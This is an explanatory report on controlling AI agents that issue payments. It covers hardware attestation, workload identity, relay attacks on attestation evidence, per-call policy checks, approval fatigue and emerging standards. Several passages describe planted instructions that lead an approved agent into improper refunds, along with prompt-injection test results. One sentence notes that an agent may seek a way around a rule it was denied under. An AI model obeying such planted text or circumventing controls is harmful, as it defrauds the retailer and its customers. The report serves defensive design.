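The new attributes must come from the verifier's signed result, because an altered program could claim to be any build. If the result is missing, the rule doesn't match and the system refuses by default. The retailer should add the same conditions to `large_refund`, or an altered program could still ask a supervisor to approve a €350 refund. `agent.model` is reliable only if whoever runs the model also attests it.

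### SPIFFE and workload identity

With a workload identity, one issuer checks the chip's evidence and provides a credential that other services can already read. If the gateway checked the evidence itself, every service the agent uses would have to support reports from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. An IETF draft describes how a program in a TEE can obtain stable credentials this way. The program can then keep the same name across updates, even though each update changes its measurement.

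The best-known standard for workload identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It gives a running program a short-lived certificate or token containing a name such as `spiffe://retailer.example/support-agent`. SPIRE, SPIFFE's reference implementation, checks properties of the program before issuing the certificate or token. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies using SPIFFE in production.

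SPIRE's developers call this check "attestation", but it is often much weaker than the hardware evidence described earlier. SPIRE commonly gets a program's account and container image from the operating system or container platform, and an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify this information. A retailer that wants the identity to depend on a TEE must make the issuer require TEE evidence.

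Two copies of the support agent could have the same SPIFFE name but different system prompts, so the refund rule checks the build and model as well as the name.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for controlling agents, gives each agent a SPIFFE identity and a second, short-lived token that covers one class of action and is tied to the TEE's measurement. The retailer could therefore withdraw the agent's right to issue refunds without revoking its identity.

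### Why the result needs a key

Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. A key-bound token includes a public key, and the sender must prove that it holds the matching private key. If that private key never leaves the TEE, a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it on another machine. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), a draft standard, defines a key-bound token for individual requests and a certificate for the connection that carries them.

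For the refund, the same key has to appear at every stage:

`evidence for key K → identity for key K → request signed with key K`

In the relay attack described earlier, an altered server, B, presents genuine evidence from an approved server, A. If the issuer doesn't compare the key in the evidence with the key in B's application, B gets a valid identity for its own key. Reddy (2026) warns of this weakness in procedures that validate the evidence and the key separately.

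*Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006) describes the same attack on web servers. It proposes recording the server's connection certificate in the TPM's log. A's evidence then includes A's certificate, which doesn't match the one B uses for its connection.

B could also steal A's private key. Another certificate would tie A's domain name to the signing key inside A's TPM, which B can't copy. But if A is still running, B could use the stolen key to open a connection and relay A's genuine evidence over it, and all the certificates would match.

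Binding the evidence to the connection closes this gap. Each encrypted connection has its own secrets, from which both ends can calculate a shared value. The approved program includes its connection's value in the data that the chip signs:

`report data = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ connection value)`

B's connection to the gateway and its connection to A have different values. A's evidence contains the value for the connection between A and B, so the gateway rejects the evidence.

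Designers have repeatedly failed to bind attestation evidence to the connection it is sent over. Sardar (2025) analysed two ways of adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, and found this flaw in both. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, reports a similar flaw in a real product, and the public vulnerability database lists that flaw as high severity. The IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) is meant to prevent such relay attacks, but it is still a draft.

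### When a proxy breaks the connection

Many companies put a proxy in front of their servers that decrypts incoming traffic and sends it on over a second connection. Ritz (2026) explains in *SEAT Proxies* that attestation evidence bound to one connection then can't be used to verify the machine at the far end of the other.

*WIMSE Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026) instead proposes sending the attestation information with the request, along with the workload's identity token and a proof that the sender holds its key. All three refer to the same public key, and the proxy can pass them on unchanged. *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) proposes putting measurements in the identity token itself, so a decision point can apply its policy without first fetching the full evidence. Both proposals are early drafts.

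Liu and colleagues bind the token to the request with DPoP, an existing method in which the sender signs the request's address and type. The standard DPoP signature doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain a refund's amount, so a compromised proxy could change €80 to €180 without invalidating the proof. *aiAuthZ* makes a related criticism of SPIFFE and token-based identity, which cover a workload, session or token but not each tool call's message. For payments, the host should sign the whole call, including its arguments.

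### Releasing a secret to approved code

A simpler way to combine attestation with access is to have a key service hold the payment credential and release it only to a program whose evidence matches an approved value. The IETF's *RATS Key Negotiation Integration* (2026), also a draft, describes how key services can use attestation results this way.

*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek's slide presentation for the certificate company DigiCert, applies the method to an MRI scanner with an AI diagnostic model. The model's weights stay encrypted until the scanner passes attestation. This protects the weights from the hospital and prevents a tampered system from running the model.

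The payment service needs no changes, because it receives the same credential as before. But the key service decides only when it releases the credential. After that, the support program can use the credential for an €80 refund on its ticket or a €200 refund on a stranger's order. If the program later fails a check, the key service can refuse the next release, but the credential already in the program's memory works until it expires or the payment service cancels it.

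In a demonstration log from Trzupek, the system attests a machine and issues it a certificate that contains the measurement and is valid for 90 days. That certificate would soon fail the refund rule's one-hour condition.

Releasing a secret works well for model weights, which a program needs once at the start. For refunds, the retailer could release the payment credential to an attested gateway instead of to the agent, so that the gateway checks every use of the credential against the rules.

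### At start, every hour or before each refund?

| When the server attests | What the check can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At start | An altered program, model or policy | Any change after the start, including the retailer's withdrawal of a build | One check |
| Every hour | A malicious program that started later, if the system records it; a withdrawn build | A change since the last check; a takeover that alters only memory | 24 checks a day |
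| Before each refund | The same changes, before the next payment | A takeover that alters only memory | One check per refund, and no refunds while the verifier is down |

With hourly attestation checks, an intruder who starts a malicious program at a random moment has an average of 30 minutes before the next check. At two calls a second, the program could make 3,600 calls on average and 7,200 at most. The rules on each action would still apply to those calls.

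Sailer and colleagues called their repeated checks an "integrity heartbeat". The first check of a laptop took about three seconds. Later checks needed only a new signature, which took about a fifth of a second, and the hashes of any newly loaded programs. At that speed, hourly signatures would take less than five seconds a day. A signature before every call would take up 40% of the time of an agent making two calls a second, but would hardly matter for an agent that issues one refund per ticket. These timings come from 2004 hardware and unoptimised software.

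Frequent checks help only if the measurement can change. SEV-SNP's launch measurement stays the same until the virtual machine restarts, so the retailer also needs one of the registers described earlier that can record programs as they load. AEGIS, Li and colleagues' system, reports every second, but it monitors the agent's actions, so it would not replace these measurements.

The list of approved builds can also change while the machine stays the same. If the retailer removes a flawed build from the list, the decision point can refuse that build's next refund request without new evidence, because the rule compares `agent.build` with the current list at each call. A system that checks only for a valid workload identity would keep accepting the flawed build until the identity expired.

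The retailer can set different intervals for different actions. Evidence from start-up may be enough for reading an order, and evidence from the last hour for refunds up to €200, while larger refunds may need new evidence. A refusal also shouldn't interrupt an action in progress. Trzupek recommends that a scanner enforce attestation at start-up and when it requests a key, but never while a patient is being scanned. Likewise, the gateway should refuse a refund before the payment starts.

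### What each combination leaves open

| | No check on each action | Rules check each action |
|---|---|---|
| **No attestation** | An altered program refunds any order for any amount. | An altered program issues only permitted refunds but copies customers' addresses to an outside server. |
| **Attested program** | The approved program follows a planted note and refunds €200 on a stranger's order. | The approved program follows a planted note and refunds €80 on its own ticket. |

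A check on whether the refund fits the customer's request might catch the last failure, subject to the error rates described earlier. The table also assumes that the rules run outside the support program. If they run inside an unattested support program, an intruder can remove them, and the top-right case becomes the top-left one.

### Whose reference values count?

The payment service may belong to another company, which didn't choose the support program and may never have seen its code. The service can check AMD's signature, the nonce and the key without relying on the retailer, but it can't judge the software from reference values that the retailer supplies.

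The payment service could approve every retailer's software itself, but it would have to review each new release. Model weights and adapters also don't yet have standard formats for exchanging reference values, Trzupek notes, although firmware does.

A more manageable option is to attest only the gateway that enforces the refund rules. Many retailers could run the same open-source gateway, so one independent review would cover all of them. The payment service could verify that the gateway had applied a particular policy, but not which model had proposed the refund.

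Workload identities have a similar limit between companies. Two companies can exchange their issuers' public keys and recognise each other's SPIFFE names. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, notes that SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure where a program runs. The payment service has no knowledge or control of the retailer's servers, so it can verify only that the retailer's issuer vouched for the agent.

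### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. ATI checks the sender's key and certificate, compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, applies rules to each tool call, and logs the allowed actions.

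The researchers simulated eight organisations, each with agents for admissions, financial aid and other offices. They tried 14 attacks, mostly 75 times each, on five language models, and added ATI's checks one group at a time. Language models then judged whether each attack had been stopped. Three of the attacks show what attestation and rules on actions each contribute:

| Checks in use | Swapped model | Outside request to change records | Planted instructions |
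|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and certificates | 0% stopped | 13% stopped | 52% stopped |
| The same, plus attestation | 100% | 16% | 52% |
| The same, plus rules on each action | 100% | 71% | 52% |

In the second attack, one organisation tells another to mark a student as graduated. The request comes from a known agent with an approved configuration, so only the rule against outside changes can block it. Neither control affected the results for planted instructions, where the 52% reflects how often the models themselves resisted. Nguyen and Husain did not test the action rules without attestation. They treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, so the rise from 13% to 16% is too small to distinguish from noise.

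The tests simulated attestation, without signed hardware evidence. One process ran all eight organisations and compared the model, a tool's name and a hash of the prompt with stored values once, when a request first entered the simulated network. The 100% result shows that the comparison detects a swapped model when the software reports the model accurately. The tests did not include an attacker who tried to falsify that report.

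The timing has the same limitation. ATI's checks took about 174 microseconds per request. Attestation, without the prompt's hash, took 0.2 microseconds of that. In Jin and colleagues' tests, signing one attestation document took about 0.1 seconds, roughly half a million times as long as ATI's attestation step.

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package in which the receiving organisation checks the caller's configuration. The caller's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, the caller's host reports what the agent is running, and the receiver compares the two. The comparison could expose an employee who swaps the model on an honest host, but a dishonest company controls both values and can make them match.

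Nguyen and Husain credit this check between organisations with stopping the swapped model and two other attacks, but their results come from the simulation, not the package. They acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify its report and that hardware evidence would strengthen the design. Even with that evidence, the caller would choose the approved values.

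## What makes these controls hard to run at scale?

Even when every organisation involved is honest, someone has to run these checks on every call and keep the facts they rely on correct. This is manageable for the retailer's support agent, which makes about three calls per ticket. But an agent that reconciles a month of supplier invoices might make 40 calls in one task, and a large company may run hundreds of such agents, so small delays, rare mistakes and routine updates add up.

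### How much delay do the checks add?

Suppose, for illustration, that a decision by local rules takes 1 millisecond (ms), looking up one attribute takes 20 ms, and a language model's judgement takes 1.5 seconds. For comparison, *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system that enforces rules for agents in the operating system, puts one turn of a language model at 2 to 10 seconds. At that speed, the agent's own model would take 80 to 400 seconds for 40 calls.

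| Check on each call | Time per call | Added to a 40-call task | Compared with the model's own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules | 1 ms | 0.04 seconds | 0.01% to 0.05% |
| Three attribute lookups, one after another | 60 ms | 2.4 seconds | 0.6% to 3% |
| A language model's judgement | 1.5 seconds | 60 seconds | 15% to 75% |

If the system sends the three lookups at the same time, they add 0.8 seconds instead of 2.4.

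Real policy engines are at least as fast as assumed in the first row. *Cedar* (2024) timed the Cedar policy language on three sample applications, with all policies and data already in memory. The median decision took 4 to 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) in a document-sharing application and about 11 in a code-hosting one. In the document-sharing application, Rego took 76 microseconds with five users, groups, documents and folders, and 676 with fifty of each. The test favors Cedar because all three applications use inherited permissions, which Cedar handles directly and Rego must compute with a general graph search. Even at 676 microseconds per decision, Rego would add only 0.03 seconds to a 40-call task.

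Reported speeds are similar for systems built for agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median check time of 0.19 ms at the server and 0.72 ms from the agent's side, based on replaying recorded requests with 32 agents running at once. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a guard for agents on a personal computer, reports an average of 0.198 ms over nine test calls, although the nine times it lists average 0.23 ms. ActPlane added 1.9% to 8.4% to the running time of whole workloads, with a smaller effect in agent work because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. The researchers used rules that never matched, so these figures exclude the time a refusal takes.

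Fetching the attributes takes longer than applying the rules, and the Cedar benchmark doesn't include the fetching. Measurements of Google's Zanzibar give a better idea of the total time, because the system both stores and evaluates permissions for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. *Zanzibar*, Google's 2019 paper on the system, reports more than 10 million queries a second on more than 10,000 servers. At the busiest point of a sample week, half of the checks finished within about 3 ms, 99% within 20 ms and 99.9% within 93 ms. Forty checks run one after another at the median speed would take about 0.12 seconds, plus network time between the agent and the server.

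Those times apply to checks that can use data at least ten seconds old. Checks that need newer data are often considerably slower because they have to contact another region, and Google's services made about a hundred times fewer of these checks. The retailer requires a ticket's status to be no more than five seconds old, so every refund would fall into the slower group. Zanzibar also bases its decisions on relationships, so it could confirm that an order belongs to the agent's ticket, but another component would have to compare the refund with €200.

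A language model's judgement is the only check that adds a delay users are likely to notice, and MetaPermit requires that judgement for every call. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that uses a model less often. The model writes one policy before the task starts, and ordinary code then checks most calls. A model judges a call only when the policy includes a question that code can't answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

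### Rare mistakes in long tasks

Suppose a check wrongly denies 1% of legitimate calls, and the mistakes are independent. The share of tasks with at least one wrong denial depends on the number of calls:

```
3 calls:     1 − 0.99³    =  3%
40 calls:    1 − 0.99⁴⁰   = 33%
100 calls:   1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰  = 63%
```

To interrupt no more than 5% of 40-call tasks, the check could wrongly deny only about one call in 780. The retailer would need about 2,300 legitimate calls in a row without a wrong denial to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. In *AgentWall*'s nine test calls, the guard made one mistake. It blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have referred the decision to a person.

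In practice the mistakes will cluster. A wrong label on one customer's record might block every call that touches the record and no others. In the extreme case, a 1% error rate per call would wrongly deny every call in 1% of tasks and none in the rest. The same error rate can mean very different amounts of lost work, so the retailer needs to count interrupted tasks as well as wrong denials.

An agent can sometimes continue a task after a wrong denial. Sapien returns the refusal to the agent with feedback, so it can correct the call without involving the user. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested this kind of enforcement on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks. In runs where the system denied at least one call, agents followed the rules better and maintained their task success. Those agents had broken a rule and could fix their mistake. But when a wrong label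 causes the denial, the agent can't fix it, so it will either give up or look for a way around the rule.

### Approvals that nobody reads

The retailer could send doubtful calls to a person, but people's time is limited. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and a supervisor spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in a working day. If only the 5% of refunds above €200 need approval, one supervisor can review them in an hour and 40 minutes.

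Supervisors who get too many approval requests stop reading them. NIST bases its warning about this consent fatigue on experience with login prompts and gives no measurements for agents. The retailer could measure the fatigue by occasionally inserting test requests that supervisors should obviously refuse and counting how many they approve.

Sending too few requests is also a problem. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request may then reach the supervisor only after the agent has prepared an irreversible transaction, when there is little left to decide.

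In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 38% of respondents required human approval when an agent exceeded its scope, 24% required a log entry, and only 11% blocked the action automatically. If agents often exceed their scope, the organisations that require approval may be producing the stream of prompts that NIST warns about.

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy. The supervisor would approve a whole plan, such as reading one order, refunding up to €350 and emailing the customer, instead of approving the three calls separately. This works when the agent can predict its steps, but CaMeL's failures on open-ended tasks suggest that agents often can't. Each change to the plan also needs another approval.

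Requests for human input can also be dangerous. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user how to proceed. NIST notes that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. Despite the protocol's warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, a user who is used to answering every prompt may type the password.

### When the decision service is down

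Each service that a refund depends on adds another possible point of failure. Suppose a refund needs the decision point, the ticket database, the identity issuer and the attestation verifier, and each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work at once 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time. In a 30-day month, the retailer couldn't check refunds for a total of almost three hours.

Google kept its authorization system, Zanzibar, available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which is less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter. But Google counts an ordinary check towards availability if it succeeds within five seconds. An agent task with 40 calls, each checked in turn, could therefore wait more than three minutes even while the service met its availability target.

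During an outage, the enforcement point has to either block calls or let them through. Blocking is the right choice for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour for €80 but the retailer may never recover a payment to a criminal. If the system let refunds through, an attacker could also overload the decision point and then issue refunds without checks.

Blocking a hospital's agent from reading a patient's allergies during an outage may do more harm than letting it read the record without a fresh check. Whether blocking or allowing is safer therefore depends on the action, and the organisation should decide for each tool before the first outage.

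The retailer can avoid this choice in some cases by keeping a copy of the policy at the gateway. A small engine such as Cedar can then apply the rules without contacting another machine, so an outage affects only the attributes stored elsewhere. For small refunds, the retailer might accept a ticket status up to ten minutes old, with a limit of €1,000 in total refunds per outage. A criminal could exploit this allowance, but the retailer would know in advance the most it could lose.

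An agent stuck in a loop can send thousands of requests, which may leave the decision point too busy to answer other agents. Google ran into this problem with ordinary software and limited each client's use of Zanzibar to protect the others. A company with hundreds of agents needs similar limits for each one.

### Writing rules and proving things about them

The refund policy takes about a dozen lines, but a company needs rules for every tool its agents use. Google's services had more than 1,500 permission configurations in Zanzibar, with a median length of about 500 lines and some running to thousands of lines.

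Testing starts with calls near the limits. For example, the refund rule should allow €200 and send €200.01 to a supervisor. Before a new version takes effect, the retailer can also run last week's calls through it and review every decision that changes. This reveals many mistakes, but only in situations that came up last week.

Automated analysis can check a policy against every possible request. *Cedar* describes a tool that turns policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

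Suppose the retailer replaces a rule about the action group `payments` with a rule that names `issue_refund`. The two rules are equivalent as long as the group contains only `issue_refund`, but if a colleague adds `issue_store_credit` to the group, only the old rule covers store credit. The developers tested such changes on their three sample applications. The solver confirmed the correct versions in about 45 to 120 ms and found the faulty ones in about 55 to 135 ms, which is fast enough to run the check whenever somebody edits a rule.

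They also proved on paper that the analysis is sound and complete, meaning that it misses no differences and raises no false alarms. In 2024 they were still working on a computer-checked version of the proof. Rego has no such guarantee because it belongs to a more expressive family of languages, in which no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

The retailer could use this analysis to prove that no request above €200 passes without a supervisor's approval. That would catch the programmer's €2,000 error if someone had stated the €200 limit separately. But it can't show that €200 is a sensible limit or that the ticket database is accurate.

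### Can language models write the policies?

A company with years of access records might prefer to derive its rules from them. More and Sural tested whether language models could do this. They generated artificial data, using ten hidden rules to determine whether each of 15 users could access each of 15 resources. They gave the models these 225 decisions and the users' and resources' attributes, and asked for a policy that reproduced the decisions.

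Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the decisions almost perfectly in all five test cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 80% accuracy, while ChatGPT scored poorly in three cases. These results somewhat overstate the models' performance, because when a model's accuracy or precision fell below 90%, the researchers ran it again and kept the better result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, also had trouble when it could write deny rules as well as allow rules. Its accuracy fell to 45% in one case. In another it was 87%, but none of the access it granted was correct. A policy that refused everyone would have scored just as well, because about 87% of the decisions were refusals.

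More and Sural found that as they added users and resources, accuracy fell and the policies grew longer. They estimate that a 1% error rate across 10,000 decisions would require about 100 extra rules for exceptions. Models released since then may do better, but even a policy that reproduces old records perfectly will preserve any mistakes in them, because the records show what the system allowed, which may include access that people should have lost years ago.

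Sapien has a model write a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model never sees text from emails or web pages, so a planted instruction can't influence what it writes. A policy for the missing parcel might look like this in simplified form:

```
read_order → order,  then  issue_refund(id = order.id, amount ≤ order.price)
```

The agent must read an order before issuing a refund, and the refund must match what it read. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the policy is incomplete until the agent fetches the list, and Sapien then fills in the missing part.

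In tests with four models, agents using Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents without restrictions. Tiffany and colleagues then checked whether a completely hijacked agent could carry out each attack without breaking the policy. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. So a model can write useful policies without a person reviewing each one, but those policies leave more gaps in long tasks.

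A vague request produces a broad policy. Like MetaPermit, Sapien assumes an honest user, so the retailer would still need its own €200 limit.

### Labels, registers and the 28% figure

Every rule that uses a data label depends on somebody applying that label correctly. In a company with a million documents, a 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong labels. Changing the labels can also break rules. If a records manager renames "private" to "confidential" and nobody updates the policy, a rule that blocks emails containing data labeled "private" no longer matches anything, and the system sends those emails without reporting an error.

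Organisations need a register of their agents that lists each one's owner, tools and purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) found that only 21% of organisations kept one in real time. Another 32% had records that they updated less often, 32% planned to build a register within a year, and 8% had none. The earlier figure that only 28% of organisations can trace their agents' actions comes from the same survey.

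The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, so the 28% is about 80 people. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. According to the alliance's press release, the 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) instead has "a human sponsor", the same wording as the earlier figure. Tracing a refund to the support program is much easier than tracing it to the clerk who started the program, so if the press release reflects the question that respondents answered, fewer than 28% may be able to identify the person.

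The respondents weren't a random sample, and they judged their own organisations. But 84% doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access, so they don't seem to have exaggerated their abilities. In the alliance's other survey, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about, and no register covers those.

### Keeping reference values current

Measuring each part of the agent separately reduces the number of reference values, as in the earlier comparison of 18 with 360, but somebody still has to update them. Suppose the retailer changes its support program every week, its prompt twice a week, its firmware and policy every month, and its model four times a year:

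```
52 + 104 + 12 + 12 + 4 = 184 new reference values a year
```

That is roughly one every two days for a single agent, and each one needs a review.

The retailer has to publish the new reference value before it installs the new version, or the gateway will refuse every refund from the updated servers. While the update spreads from server to server, the gateway must accept both versions. Afterward, the retailer has to withdraw the old value, or an intruder can install an old version with a known flaw and still pass the check. But if the retailer withdraws it too soon, it can't return to the old version if the new one fails.

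The retailer doesn't control every update. A cloud company may replace the firmware on its servers, which changes their measurements. When a serious processor flaw is discovered, verifiers should require the repaired firmware, but servers that haven't received it will fail the check. The retailer must then choose between running fewer servers and accepting a known weakness for a few days.

Automation can handle most of this. The system that builds the support program can calculate the new value, sign it and publish it in one step. Because an intruder could take over that system, a second person should approve each release.

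### Hardware, formats and old systems

Attestation restricts which machines an agent can run on. AMD introduced SEV-SNP with its 2021 server processors, and the H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode, so a company with older equipment has to buy or rent new machines. Spare servers need the same features. If a data centre fails and only ordinary machines are free, a retailer whose agents issue refunds must either stop refunds or relax its rules during an emergency, when an attack would be hardest to notice.

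The cost depends heavily on what the company protects. The 18.5-fold price difference that Jin and colleagues found for a small bot isn't a typical surcharge. Running the language model in a protected environment requires a confidential GPU, but an ordinary confidential virtual machine is enough to attest only the gateway that checks refunds. A retailer on a limited budget could reasonably start with the gateway.

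Attestation reports from AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and TPMs have different fields, certificate chains and ways of numbering firmware versions. The same support program also has different measurements on AMD and Intel servers, so a retailer that uses both needs two reference values for each build. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token gives the contents a common format, but somebody still has to write and maintain the software that interprets each manufacturer's evidence, and decide whether a given AMD firmware version is as safe as a given Intel one.

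Many companies leave this work to the manufacturers' verification services, as Cohere does with Intel's and NVIDIA's. If the retailer does the same, its refunds depend on those services. Suppose the servers attest every hour and the refund rule accepts evidence up to 60 minutes old. If the verification service fails at a random moment, each server can keep issuing refunds for another 30 minutes on average. Verifying the evidence in-house avoids this dependence, but the retailer must keep up with new certificates, revocation lists and security notices itself.

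Old systems often can't support these controls. A stock database from 2010 can't produce signed measurements, and an old payment service may accept only a static key. Operators usually put an attested gateway in front of the old system, give the gateway the key and block every other route. The gateway's evidence covers only the gateway, so the payment service behind it could still be running altered software.

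If the retailer exempts machines that can't produce evidence, an intruder can use the exemption by preventing an altered server from sending any. The gateway can't distinguish that server from an old one that can't produce evidence, so an altered program can do anything the retailer allows without evidence. That risk may be acceptable for reading a product's price, but it isn't for issuing a refund.

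### What can a company deploy now?

The large cloud companies already offer part of what the retailer needs. Surapani and colleagues assess three of them in a review that covers developments up to mid-2026. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can restrict an agent to certain groups of actions. Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder can give each tool its own credential with limited permissions. Microsoft's Azure gives a running program its own identity and attaches roles to that identity.

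With any of the three, the retailer could let the support agent use `issue_refund` and block the agent from the payroll system. But the agent's credential doesn't record which ticket justifies the refund, and the payment service receives the agent's identity but not the limits the clerk set. None of the three services takes into account what the agent read before it made the call. The retailer has to build those checks itself.

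Standards bodies have finished some of the missing connections and are still working on others:

| What the retailer needs | What it can use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identity for its own agent | SPIFFE or a cloud company's workload identity | A reliable way to recognise a customer's personal agent |
| Permission for one order and amount | Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth | A link to the task that justifies the refund |
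| A common format for access decisions | The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API, also called AuthZEN | A standard decision that means "ask a person" |
| Limits that follow a request from agent to agent | Macaroons, in systems built to accept them | A finished standard; Transaction Tokens are still in development |
| Evidence of the code behind a request | Each manufacturer's attestation reports | A finished standard for sending the evidence with the request |

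Rich Authorization Requests show how much difference a format can make. An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label such as `refunds:write`, which covers every order. With the extension, the host can request permission for something much narrower:

```
type:    refund
order:   4471
amount:  80 EUR
```

The restriction works only if the payment service enforces these fields.

Besides the gap in the Model Context Protocol's rules on delegation, companies have to deal with customers' agents. A retailer, for example, has no control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has given it her password, the retailer may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at separate agent credentials tied to the agents' users, but this work is at an early stage.

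### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is considering building a tested example, which would save each company from assembling these pieces alone. Booth and colleagues published the project's concept paper on 5 February 2026 and invited comments until 2 April. They proposed to show how existing identity standards could work for software and AI agents. According to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), there were more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration project is planned.

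In September the centre outlined a demonstration in a DevSecOps environment, where developers build security checks into writing and releasing software. The source is FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece by the head of a security company, which gives no further details. Agents that write and release code are a sensible place to start, because they can do a lot of damage and their work leaves detailed records. But the demonstration might not cover customers who write hostile delivery notes, or payments that nobody can reverse.

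NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses the term "SI agents", short for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI agents". The centre has published a summary of the comments and will accept feedback on new material as it appears, with no fixed deadline. In November 2026 the page still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and the centre was still asking whether a demonstration or some other kind of guidance would be more useful.
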